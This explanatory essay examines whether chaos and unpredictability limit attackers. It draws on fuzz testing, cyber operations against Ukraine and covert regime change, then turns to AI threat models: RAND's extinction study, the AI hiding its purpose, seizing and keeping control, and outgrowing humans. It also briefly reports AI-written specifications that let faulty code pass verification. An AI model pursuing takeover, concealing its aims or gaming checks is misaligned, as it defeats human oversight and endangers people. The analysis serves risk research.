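Until recently such proofs took too much work for most software. CompCert, a verified program for translating C code into machine instructions, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. AI coding agents ported it to Lean in six weeks (*CompCert4Lean*, 2026), although porting a proof is easier than inventing one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) gives the size of the work in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. One of the bugs Claude found along the way appears only when a program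 decodes an image file of about 64 megabytes, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Random testing would be very unlikely to find it.

#### What to prove

A proof establishes only what its specification states, and writing a good specification is now often the hardest part. When Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, the team spent most of its effort on specifications. The team concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", as Tom's Hardware reports.

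*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems from open-source software. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every test still failed on some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85 to 95 percent. When the model had to write its own specifications, its success rate did not improve, and only 56 percent of those specifications passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour and did not constrain the rest.

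A weak specification can make a faulty program look safe. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, the checker will accept a program that always returns 0. The researchers also used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified code. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 1.9 percent of those had a proof tied to a definition in a separate specification. They caution that a proof without this tie isn't necessarily empty. Even with their own method, which requires the tie, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

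#### What lies outside the model

Even a perfect specification describes only a model of the machine and its surroundings. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified version of Linux. The proof of Signal's encryption would not reveal added code that copies messages before the app encrypts them. Inc. Russia reports that the software company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws by testing the verified code.

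Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, raised this objection in a debate with Boaz Barak, who had argued that hacking is a fairly well-specified task. She granted that engineers could in theory specify how software should behave and verify that it always does. But she argued that for many real systems, writing the specification would take a colossal effort, and the proof would hold only if its model of the system was accurate. If the model assumes that the hardware works perfectly, an attacker can exploit a hardware fault that the proof doesn't cover. In some memory chips, for example, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row can change the data in the next. A program can use this to alter data it has no permission to write, even if all the software meets its specification.

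Verification is still useful despite this objection, because an attacker who can no longer use any flaw in the software has to find one in the hardware, the specification or the people who use the system, and these are often harder to reach from a distance. Barak also noted that defenders could search for flaws with the same AI tools as attackers, so the balance need not shift to either side even without verified software. Kosoy thought the problem was much worse outside software, and asked how anyone would verify that measures against a biological attack are foolproof. Engineers know what a processor's parts are and how they should behave. Nobody has a comparable description of the human body or a city's population, so defenders against a biological attack can test and monitor but can't prove that no flaw remains.

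## What human conflict shows about breaking and directing

We have to learn from past attempts how hard it is to break a city or a government, and how much harder it is to direct one. The evidence is best for software, because researchers can repeat an attack on a program thousands of times and count every failure.

### Crashing a program and taking control of it

One night in the late 1980s, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line. Rain caused the line to add stray characters to what he typed, and he was surprised that these crashed several standard programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So tested this deliberately in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). They fed streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 programs, including text editors and compilers, on several versions of the Unix operating system. Depending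 on the version, between 24.5 and 33.3 percent of the programs crashed or hung, meaning that they kept running without responding properly.

The test required no knowledge of how the programs worked, so it is close to the random push in the stability models. People had used the programs daily for years but had typed mostly sensible commands, so the programs' record of reliability was poor evidence of how they would handle gibberish.

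The percentages exaggerate how fragile the programs were. They give the share of programs that failed at least one test, and a stream of 100,000 characters gives a program many chances to fail. If each character had one chance in 20,000 of starting a fatal sequence, a program would survive 1,000 characters 95 percent of the time but 100,000 characters less than 1 percent of the time.

Later tests found that programs long exposed to bad input from outsiders were sturdier. When Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1995 for *Fuzz Revisited*, they could not crash any of the network services they tried, which are programs that answer requests from other computers. The ordinary Unix programs had also improved, though many still failed. Windows programs did worse. Miller and Cooksey recall that in a test from 2000, random mouse clicks and keystrokes crashed or hung at least 45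 percent of those tested.

In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the test three decades after the first one. They found that 12 percent of the programs failed on Linux, 16 percent on macOS and 19 percent on FreeBSD, another descendant of Unix. The rate had been 9 percent on Linux in 1995 and 7 percent on macOS in 2006, so they conclude that reliability has not improved since then. But their longest inputs were a thousand times longer than before. Without the failures that required more than 100,000 characters, the Linux rate falls to about 8 percent, slightly below the 1995 rate, while the macOS rate is still at least 10 percent. Some of the faults had been in the code since 1994.

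Random input also did more damage when the researchers knew something about the target. In 1995 they sent random data to programs that draw windows on a screen, and the programs often rejected it at once. When the researchers made the data look more like real mouse and keyboard events, it got further and exposed more faults.

#### From a crash to a takeover

Many of the crashes occurred because a program wrote its input past the end of the memory reserved for it, overwriting whatever was stored there. In November 1988, the graduate student Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and one way it entered machines was through the same kind of mistake. Noise on a telephone line could crash a program with this fault, but Morris's input took control of it.

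Taking over a program requires much more precision than crashing it. Suppose a fault lets the input overwrite the 32-bit number that determines which instruction the program runs next. A random value will almost always crash the program, but it will match one particular value only once in 4.3 billion tries. On Yudkowsky's scale, the crash takes almost no selection among outcomes, while the takeover takes at least 32 bits. The attacker also has to determine what the program does afterwards.

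Taking over a program requires more knowledge than crashing it, but chaos has little to do with this difference. A program that starts in the same state and receives the same input does the same thing every time, so an attacker can experiment on a private copy until the takeover works and then use the same input against every other copy. What the attacker learns stays valid until someone changes the program.

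To make attackers' knowledge of a program's memory layout go out of date sooner, most modern operating systems place the parts of a program at random positions in memory each time it starts. An attack that relies on the old positions then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. This is an unusually clear example of unpredictability hampering precise control more than disruption. Attackers have responded by first getting the program to reveal where its parts are, so that they don't have to predict the positions.

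Morris could control individual machines but not the worm as a whole. According to Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, Morris designed the worm as a harmless tool for mapping the network. But it copied itself so fast, and used so much of the network's capacity, that it disrupted much of the early internet, which he had not intended.

### Speed, intensity and control in cyber operations

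Governments that hack each other face similar difficulties. Stuxnet, malicious software that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It spread by copying itself, but its makers didn't need to predict its route. They designed it to check each computer it reached and to damage machinery only where it found the particular equipment used at Natanz.

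This precision required long preparation, and Maschmeyer cites forensic evidence that Stuxnet took five years to develop. Its makers still couldn't contain it, and in June 2010 an antivirus firm in Belarus found it on computers far from the plant. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium.

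NotPetya took about six months to prepare. In June 2017, a hacking group called Sandworm, which Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used. It then spread by itself, permanently destroying data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and reaching 64 other countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer puts the loss to Ukraine at about 0.5 percent of that year's economic output, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about 10 billion dollars.

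Nobody outside the Russian government can settle whether NotPetya's makers lost control of it. Maschmeyer argues that they did, based on forensic reports that they had underestimated how far it would spread. Others think Russia meant to warn foreign companies against doing business in Ukraine, in which case some of the damage abroad was deliberate.

#### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, explains the contrast with a trade-off. Hackers work as spies do, by secretly turning an opponent's own systems against it. They must find a weakness in a system someone else designed, exploit it undetected, and keep control long enough to produce the effect they want.

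He compares operations by their speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation takes effect after work on it begins. Intensity combines the severity of the harm with the number of targets. Control is the hackers' power over the system they have entered and over what happens as a result. He argues that improving one of these usually makes the others worse. Hackers who work faster have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. If they attack more targets, they are more likely to be noticed. To gain more control, they need more time and usually have to attack fewer targets.

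He tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine, all of which he attributes to hackers sponsored by Russia. His evidence includes interviews in Ukraine, leaked emails and forensic reports.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers failed, but the vote count was unaffected | Within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | 6 hours |
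| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine | Lost data could not be restored |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted in four countries | Damage was reversible |

BadRabbit and NotPetya offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. For BadRabbit, Sandworm reused most of NotPetya's code but made the damage reversible and required victims to click on a fake update. BadRabbit took twice as long to prepare as NotPetya and affected far fewer computers. But 65 percent of its victims were in Russia, Sandworm's own country, which hardly suggests careful aim.

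The attacks on Ukraine's power grid show that disruption can require a lot of knowledge. The hackers gained access to the control systems in about October 2014 and then needed another 14 months to learn how to operate the equipment before the first attack. In December 2015 they cut off power to less than 1 percent of the country's population, and the power companies' staff restored service by switching to manual control. The hackers then spent another year preparing an attack that could have caused lasting physical damage. It failed because they had made a basic mistake about how the equipment read network addresses, and the staff restored power even faster than before.

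Maschmeyer's idea of control therefore covers both the target system and the later consequences of an attack. An attacker needs control over the system even just to break it, as the failure in 2016 shows, but control over the consequences matters only to an attacker who cares what they are. Maschmeyer argues that an operation can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control. An attacker who doesn't care about the consequences can give up control over them to gain speed and intensity, and NotPetya suggests how much damage this can do.

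The evidence for the trilemma is thin. Five operations are too few to establish a correlation, and Maschmeyer attributes four of them to the same group. Their preparation times also overlap. The 31 months for the 2016 attack on the grid include the 19 months for the 2015 attack, and work on BadRabbit seems to have started before work on NotPetya. Maschmeyer rates the 2016 attack as more severe than the 2015 one because of the damage it could have done, although it did less damage. If he had rated them by actual damage, the attack with the longer preparation would have been the weaker one.

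Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations rarely help a state achieve its political goals, and even NotPetya didn't stop Ukraine from moving closer to the European Union. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that this conclusion ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that hackers can be useful in many settings, but their operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

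*A new and better quiet option* (Maschmeyer, 2023) divides the aims of subversion into manipulating an opponent, overthrowing its government, and eroding its strength, and finds that cyber operations can achieve only erosion. This fits the claim that unpredictability hampers disruption less than precise control, because many kinds of damage weaken a country but few make its government adopt a particular policy. But it means the disruption in these cases was mostly a nuisance, far short of a country's collapse.

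### Why states gave up biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which had begun during the Second World War. He said that these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

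Armies usually want to defeat a particular enemy by a particular time, and often to occupy its territory afterwards. A disease used as a weapon might do too little to affect a battle, or might spread to the attacker's own soldiers, allies and citizens. Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War reportedly made many Japanese soldiers ill. Commanders therefore had good reason to prefer weapons whose effects they could predict.

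Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons is weaker evidence that unpredictability hampers narrow goals than it first appears, because he also had reasons unrelated to unpredictability. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, so it gave up little by renouncing biological ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the country had nothing to gain by developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer states could copy. The administration was also under criticism for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and many people found deliberately spreading disease abhorrent. Britain, too, had given up its offensive biological programme in the 1950s, when it was building a nuclear arsenal.

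The Soviet Union reached a different conclusion from similar facts. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The programme continued, and Russia's president acknowledged it only in 1992. The weapons' unpredictability and the danger to a country's own people were not enough to make every government give them up.

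States have rarely used weapons whose effects are hard to control, but this is weak evidence about how well those weapons work, since a government may hold back because it fears retaliation. We can also infer little from it about an attacker who would accept almost any harm to others. Planners worried about effects they couldn't control mainly because their own side would have to live with them, and an AI may or may not share that fear.

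### Toppling a government and getting the policy

Governments have more often tried to change each other from within. O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) studies American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, such as by sponsoring coups or assassinating leaders. *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of the book, gives her total as 70 attempts between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them covert. War on the Rocks (2019) reports her finding that more than 60 percent of the covert attempts failed, so at most 25 succeeded. Most of the covert attempts did not stay secret, and many had harmful consequences that the planners hadn't anticipated.

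A failure rate that high suggests that most governments are fairly stable, even when a superpower tries to bring them down. But the United States chose its targets, so the rate is a poor estimate of how hard it is to topple a typical government. It is also a poor measure of how much difference the operations made. If governments each have a 10 percent chance of falling in any given year without foreign interference, about a third will fall within four years. Four-year operations that had no effect would then appear to succeed about a third of the time.

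Even when the government falls, the intervener may not get what it wants. In 1963, the United States approved a coup by South Vietnamese generals against President Ngo Dinh Diem, hoping for a government that would fight the communists more effectively. A series of short-lived governments followed, and by 1965 the United States was sending its own combat troops. In 1997, Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila take power in what became the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A year later he ordered Rwandan troops to leave, and Rwanda backed a new rebellion against him.

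In a 2016 article, *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Alexander Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke argued that imposing a new government on another country seldom improves relations with it, because the new leader also has to satisfy people at home, who often want something different from what the sponsor wants. The sponsor can choose who takes power much more easily than it can control what that person does afterwards. In the terms used for chaotic systems, installing a leader is a reach goal and keeping the leader's policy in line is a maintain goal.

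Russia's dealings with Ukraine show the same difficulty without a coup. Maschmeyer describes how Russia pressed President Viktor Yanukovych to abandon an agreement with the European Union. In November 2013, after a secret meeting with Vladimir Putin, Yanukovych withdrew from the negotiations. This was exactly the policy Russia wanted, but it lasted only a few months. Tens of thousands of people protested, and Yanukovych's government collapsed the following February. The agreement came fully into force in 2017.

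Any number for how much harder it is to direct a government than to topple it would be misleading. Researchers can count the governments that fell, but they have no equally simple count of how often interveners got the policy they wanted. Downes and O'Rourke studied relations between the intervening and target countries, which can worsen even if the intervener gets the concession it wanted. Directing a government by replacing its leader also requires toppling it first, so it could not succeed more often than toppling does, even if foreign politics were perfectly predictable.

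Interveners sometimes succeed by staying involved. After the Second World War, the Allies occupied West Germany and Japan for years. They wrote or supervised new laws, removed officials and changed their approach as circumstances changed. Both countries became stable democracies and allies of the United States. These cases were unusual because both countries had surrendered after a devastating war and had strong institutions to build on. Still, they show that an occupier can sometimes achieve precise political goals if it can observe the results of its actions and has the force to correct them. Most covert operations give up much of this ability because an intervener hiding its role can't openly keep supervising the new government.

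### Unrecorded failures and specific aims

The historical record probably makes sabotage look easier than it is, because an attack usually goes unreported if, for example, nobody opens the malicious file. Maschmeyer studied five major operations that researchers know about because they had visible effects. His cases would look the same even if a hundred other attempts had achieved nothing. O'Rourke counted failures as well as successes, which is one reason her figures give such a different impression of how easily attackers succeed.

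Some attacks are missing for the opposite reason. A spy who influences a minister for years without being caught leaves no scandal, and a thief who takes over a computer may not want its owner to find out. Precise control often depends on secrecy, so its successes may be harder to count than its failures, whereas a crash or a blackout is hard to miss.

The damage may also be brief. Restarting a crashed program often takes only seconds, and Ukrainian engineers restored power in hours. Counting a blackout as a success for the attacker treats disruption as a reach goal. Keeping the country without power would have been a maintain goal, and it would have taken far more effort because the attacker would have had to defeat the repair crews every day. NotPetya was worse because it destroyed data, but most of the affected companies rebuilt their systems.

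History has few examples of a capable attacker with a wide goal. People with a state's resources have usually wanted something specific, such as a friendly government or a weaker rival, and they have also wanted to survive and avoid retaliation. People who wanted only destruction have rarely had such resources. NotPetya and the Morris worm give some idea of what can happen when an attacker loses control of the consequences, but neither was an attempt to cause as much harm as possible. Such an attempt might do much more harm, or mistakes and repairs might limit it, as they limited the attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

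## Which goals of an AI attacker are wide and which are narrow

Discussions of dangerous AI often use a single word, such as "catastrophe", for very different events. An AI trying to black out a continent would need much less foresight than one trying to rule it for a century, so the claim that unpredictability barely limits an attacker fits the first goal much better than the second.

### Four goals compared

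| Goal | Width | Duration | Must the AI keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any large disruption | Very wide | Reach | No |
| Mass casualties | Wide | Reach | No |
| Human extinction | Narrow | Reach, but probably in many stages | Until nobody is left |
| Lasting takeover | Moderate | Maintain | Yes, indefinitely |

An AI whose goal is to cause any large disruption succeeds if a single power grid, port or banking system fails, whatever happens to the AI afterwards. Its main difficulty is attacking with enough force or precision, because grids and banks recover from ordinary shocks.

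Mass casualties are also a wide goal, and they sometimes happen without anyone planning them. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 50 million people. Extinction, in contrast, has not happened in the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed. If natural disasters caused extinction at a steady rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be exp(−3), or 5 percent, so the rate is probably lower. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody would be left to do the calculation if people had died out.

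Extinction is a narrow goal in practice, although it would look wide if we counted possible states, since nearly every arrangement of the matter on Earth's surface contains no people. People live almost everywhere, and any group that survives and can raise children defeats the goal. The attacker therefore has the problem that defenders usually have, where a single failure is enough to lose. Suppose that 1,000 isolated communities could each rebuild the population, and that an attack has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each one. The attack would then kill everyone only about once in 23,000 tries. To have an even chance of success, it would need to lower its chance of missing each community to about 0.07 percent.

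An attacker that is still running after its first strike can try again. If it had a 10 percent chance each year of finding each remaining community, fewer than one of the 1,000 would be left, on average, after 66 years. This assumes that communities don't get better at hiding with practice or start new ones. Extinction is also irreversible, so the attacker never has to defend what it has achieved. Something that changed the whole planet would affect all the communities at once, so their fates may not be independent.

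Takeover is a moderately wide goal. Many different arrangements of the world would leave an AI in charge, but the AI would have to stop every rival from regaining power for as long as the takeover was meant to last.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, the American research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed it, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

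The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team found disease harder to rule out. It estimated that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world. The pathogen would have to kill about 99.99998 percent to leave only 2,000. The team thought that engineered pandemics might come close to this, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them by some other means.

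The heating scenario was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could make all of it uninhabitable. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that the study calls this "a true extinction threat" but finds it unclear how AI would be instrumental. An attacker who changed the whole climate wouldn't have to find survivors one by one. But it would need large-scale manufacturing that nobody stops, so it would have to keep its purpose secret for a long time.

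The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It must have extinction as its objective.
2. It must control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It must be able to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it is doing.
4. It must be able to keep going without people to maintain it.

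None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. This supports classing extinction as a narrow goal, since an attacker who caused chaos and left the rest to chance would probably leave survivors.

The study is less reassuring about a persistent attacker. According to a passage quoted in The Sociable, a capable adversary might combine several methods, and the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. The conclusions also depend on which methods three people chose to examine. Critics point out that a much more capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to those three methods. This is a fair objection to claims that extinction is impossible, but it doesn't make extinction a wide goal, because an unknown method would also have to reach everyone.

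### Taking control and keeping it

Critics of RAND's study also argue that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone, or even very many people, to take control. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once an AI was firmly in power, it could cause extinction at any time and by any method, because nobody could stop it.

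The Dutch example shows how little killing a takeover may require, but it also shows what an occupier needs afterwards. Germany had already invaded with a large army and kept troops in the country for five years. The Netherlands had a military command that could surrender its forces, while humanity has no such command. Dutch officials, engineers and railway workers kept the country running during the occupation.

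An AI would need this kind of work even more than an army does, because it runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repair. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would have 60 percent left after ten years and 36 percent after twenty. A loss of power would stop it much sooner, since most power stations need fuel deliveries and staff. The Sociable quotes RAND's judgement that, in the disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

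The AI could solve this problem by keeping people alive and making them work, but it would then have to control them. Or it could replace them with robots, which would need parts and repairs. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update could one day turn millions of robots into tools of a hostile AI. Such robots would make it easier to take control, but to keep control without people, the AI would also need the mines, factories and chip plants that supply its machines.

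How long a takeover lasts depends on whether the risk of losing control falls over time. With a steady 1 percent chance of overthrow each year, an AI would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If the risk were 10 percent in the first year but halved each year after, the AI would have an 81 percent chance of never being overthrown. Human rulers grow old and their successors quarrel, so their risk seldom falls like this. The risk might fall this way for a ruler that didn't age and could watch everyone, and the goal of maintaining control would then be hard mainly in the first few years.

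In the usual argument for expecting a hostile AI, the AI tries to take over rather than destroy for its own sake. Grace (2022) sets out this argument before criticising it in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay for AI Impacts. The argument is that an agent that consistently pursues almost any large goal has a reason to control whatever could help it. For example, red cubes would satisfy both someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube, but both projects need energy and might run short of it. An AI with such a goal might harm people because they were in its way, but it would also have something of its own to build and protect.

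Grace adds that only agents that care about distant outcomes have much reason to take over. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess playing. Grace also doubts that AI systems must pursue their goals so relentlessly. A system might behave like a person who tries to make a supermarket chain profitable but never looks for more extreme ways to do it.

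If an AI wanted only destruction, it would probably be because a person gave it that goal. The claim that unpredictability barely limits attackers fits this kind of AI best. It fits less well for an AI that seeks resources, which is the kind to expect if the usual argument is right.

### Whether long-range planning pays

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that AI would have little advantage at planning years ahead. A lasting takeover might seem to require such planning, further ahead than any person can manage. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they accept that someone may build an AI with long-term goals. But they argue that it would compete with people who have their own AI tools for shorter tasks. To dominate those people, it would have to be much better at long-range strategy, where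 Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

In their account, a sophisticated forecast is much better than a simple rule of thumb at middle distances but loses this advantage further ahead. The logistic map behaves this way. Suppose one agent can set the starting number to within 10⁻⁶ and another only to within 10⁻³, and both want the map's value to land between 0.50 and 0.51 at a later step. At the second step, both nearly always succeed. At the tenth, the first agent still nearly always succeeds, while the second does little better than chance. By the twenty-fifth, both have a 0.64 percent chance of success.

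Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser proposes decisions and explains how each would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy that nobody can check along the way and that pays off only if the company follows it to the end. They see little evidence that such long-term strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours.

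They also doubt that developers can easily train an AI for long tasks by trial and error. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that earn a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1 percent chance at each step, about one attempt in 150 would get through 500 steps. They were writing in 2022, when this kind of training had worked mainly in games. AI systems have since learned to complete much longer tasks.

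#### The Swedish scores

As evidence from people, Barak and Edelman cite the average scores of Swedish men on the cognitive test they took when called up for military service. The last column shows how many standard deviations each score is above the average for all men.

| Occupation | Score | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
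| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

They argue that executives and politicians score lower than doctors and lawyers, even though their decisions have longer horizons or affect more people, and many of them earn more. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

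The scores are weak evidence for this. The Swedish test has a nine-point scale whose top score is only two standard deviations above average, so no group could have averaged three above. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, although running a large company involves more people and probably longer plans. The leaders of the largest companies score almost the same as lawyers. The division into long and short horizons is also doubtful. A reader of the essay commented that many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election, while scientific programmes can take decades.

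AI Impacts partly agrees with Barak and Edelman. It accepts that extra intelligence helps less in a chaotic system, but doesn't accept that the best performance then takes less skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and use. The Swedish scores could also reflect a trade-off, if companies choose leaders partly for other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. It thinks the argument shows that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

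#### Growth that never settles down

Vanessa Kosoy objected that Barak was misusing chaos theory, because wealth and technology do not settle into fixed long-run statistics. They have been growing for centuries and are still far from any physical limit, so she thought an AI had ample room to benefit from planning far ahead.

For example, suppose an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and increases its holdings by 10 percent a year, while everyone else's grow by 3 percent. Its share will reach one half when

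0.01 × 1.10ᵗ = 0.99 × 1.03ᵗ,

which gives t = ln(99)/ln(1.10/1.03) ≈ 70 years. Nobody needs to predict wars, elections or market crashes to see this, as long as the difference in growth rates survives them.

Barak replied that such a system has two parts. One is a trend, which needn't settle down but can be predicted by a fairly simple rule about as well as by anything else. The other is chaotic and amounts to noise over the long run. He expected simple rules to do best at long range because noise upsets complex ones more easily. Kosoy answered that the world contains many linked processes that move at different speeds, and that a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what to do about the fast ones.

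The growth example is consistent with both views. "Grow faster than everyone else" is a simple strategy that anyone can understand and try to copy, as Barak's answer implies. But working out how to grow at 10 percent when others grow at 3 might take a lot of intelligence, and chaos does little to limit how much that intelligence helps. The example also suggests that a takeover by growth needs few detailed forecasts, even though it takes decades.

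#### Choosing predictable plans

A capable agent can also compare many plans and pick one whose steps it can predict or correct, rather than one that depends on unpredictable events, as a good pinball player catches the ball instead of letting it bounce among the bumpers. A reader similarly told Barak and Edelman that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that gave it a significant advantage, so the two would have to rule out every such strategy.

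This reply convincingly answers the claim that chaos makes all long plans impossible. But the agent has to judge which plans are reliable, and when it picks the most promising of many, it will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated. A narrow goal also leaves fewer plans to choose from, and perhaps none that avoids the unpredictable parts of the world.

Some writers argue that an intelligent enough AI would reach its goal even though nobody could foresee how. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. A person can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

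Chess is a favourable case for this argument. It is intractable but not chaotic, and Stockfish gets the exact position before every move. Stockfish's goal is also wide, since any checkmate will do. If it had to give checkmate with a particular pawn on move 40, even a weak opponent could often stop it. Chess shows that an AI can defeat people who don't know its plan, but it can't show that an AI would succeed if it couldn't foresee the results of its own moves either.

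### The odds of a long plan

A plan with ten necessary steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, works about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With twenty steps, the chance is 12 percent, and with fifty it is 0.5 percent. For a ten-step plan to work 90 percent of the time, each step must succeed about 99 percent of the time.

These figures assume that a single failure ends the plan, but an agent can prepare fallbacks. The table shows how much fallbacks help when every action has a 90 percent chance of success and failures are independent.

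| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Ten necessary steps, no fallback | 35% |
| Two complete plans, either of which is enough | 58% |
| Three complete plans, any of which is enough | 72% |
| One plan, with a fallback for each step | 90% |
| The same, but half of all first failures end the plan | 57% |

A fallback for each step helps much more than a second complete plan, though both take at most twenty actions. Each step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens 1 percent of the time. But the agent must notice a failure before using its fallback, so fallbacks are a form of feedback. They also help much less if a failure alerts opponents. In the last row, half of all first failures leave no chance to try again, which lowers each step's chance of success from 99 percent to 94.5 percent.

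Multiplying the odds of each step can also make a plan look less likely to work than it is. Suppose an observer thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 99 percent chance of succeeding at each step, or weak, with an 81 percent chance. The observer would put the chance of success at any single step at 90 percent, and multiplying that over ten steps gives 35 percent. But the chance that all ten succeed is the average of 0.99¹⁰ and 0.81¹⁰, which is 51 percent. It is higher because an AI that has already managed nine steps is probably strong and will probably manage the tenth. For the same reason, giving RAND's four requirements separate odds and multiplying them is a bad way to estimate the risk of extinction, since an AI skilled enough to control chemical plants would probably also be good at hiding what it was doing.

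A wide goal helps an agent because it may take fewer steps and allows more fallbacks. Even a three-step plan whose steps each have a 90 percent chance of success works only 73 percent of the time. An AI that wants any large disruption can attack a port if its attack on a grid fails, but an AI that needs everyone dead can't make up for failing to kill one community by attacking another. An AI that seeks power can replace many of its steps, since money, votes and stolen computers can all give it influence, but it also has to avoid failures that reveal its intentions.

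### Copying an opponent's strategy

If an AI found a good way to gain power, people might be able to use it too. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from an argument in game theory that the second player in some symmetrical games can't have a sure way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any harmless opening move and then use the same strategy.

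In Christiano's version, for any strategy a hostile AI uses to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence must be flexible, meaning useful for many purposes, because people haven't yet decided what they want in the long run. If the AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, people could divide the other 99 percent among 99 groups that each do as well as the AI. They would then expect to keep 99 percent of the influence, however much total resources grow. In the growth example, the AI would never reach one half, because everyone else would be growing at 10 percent too.

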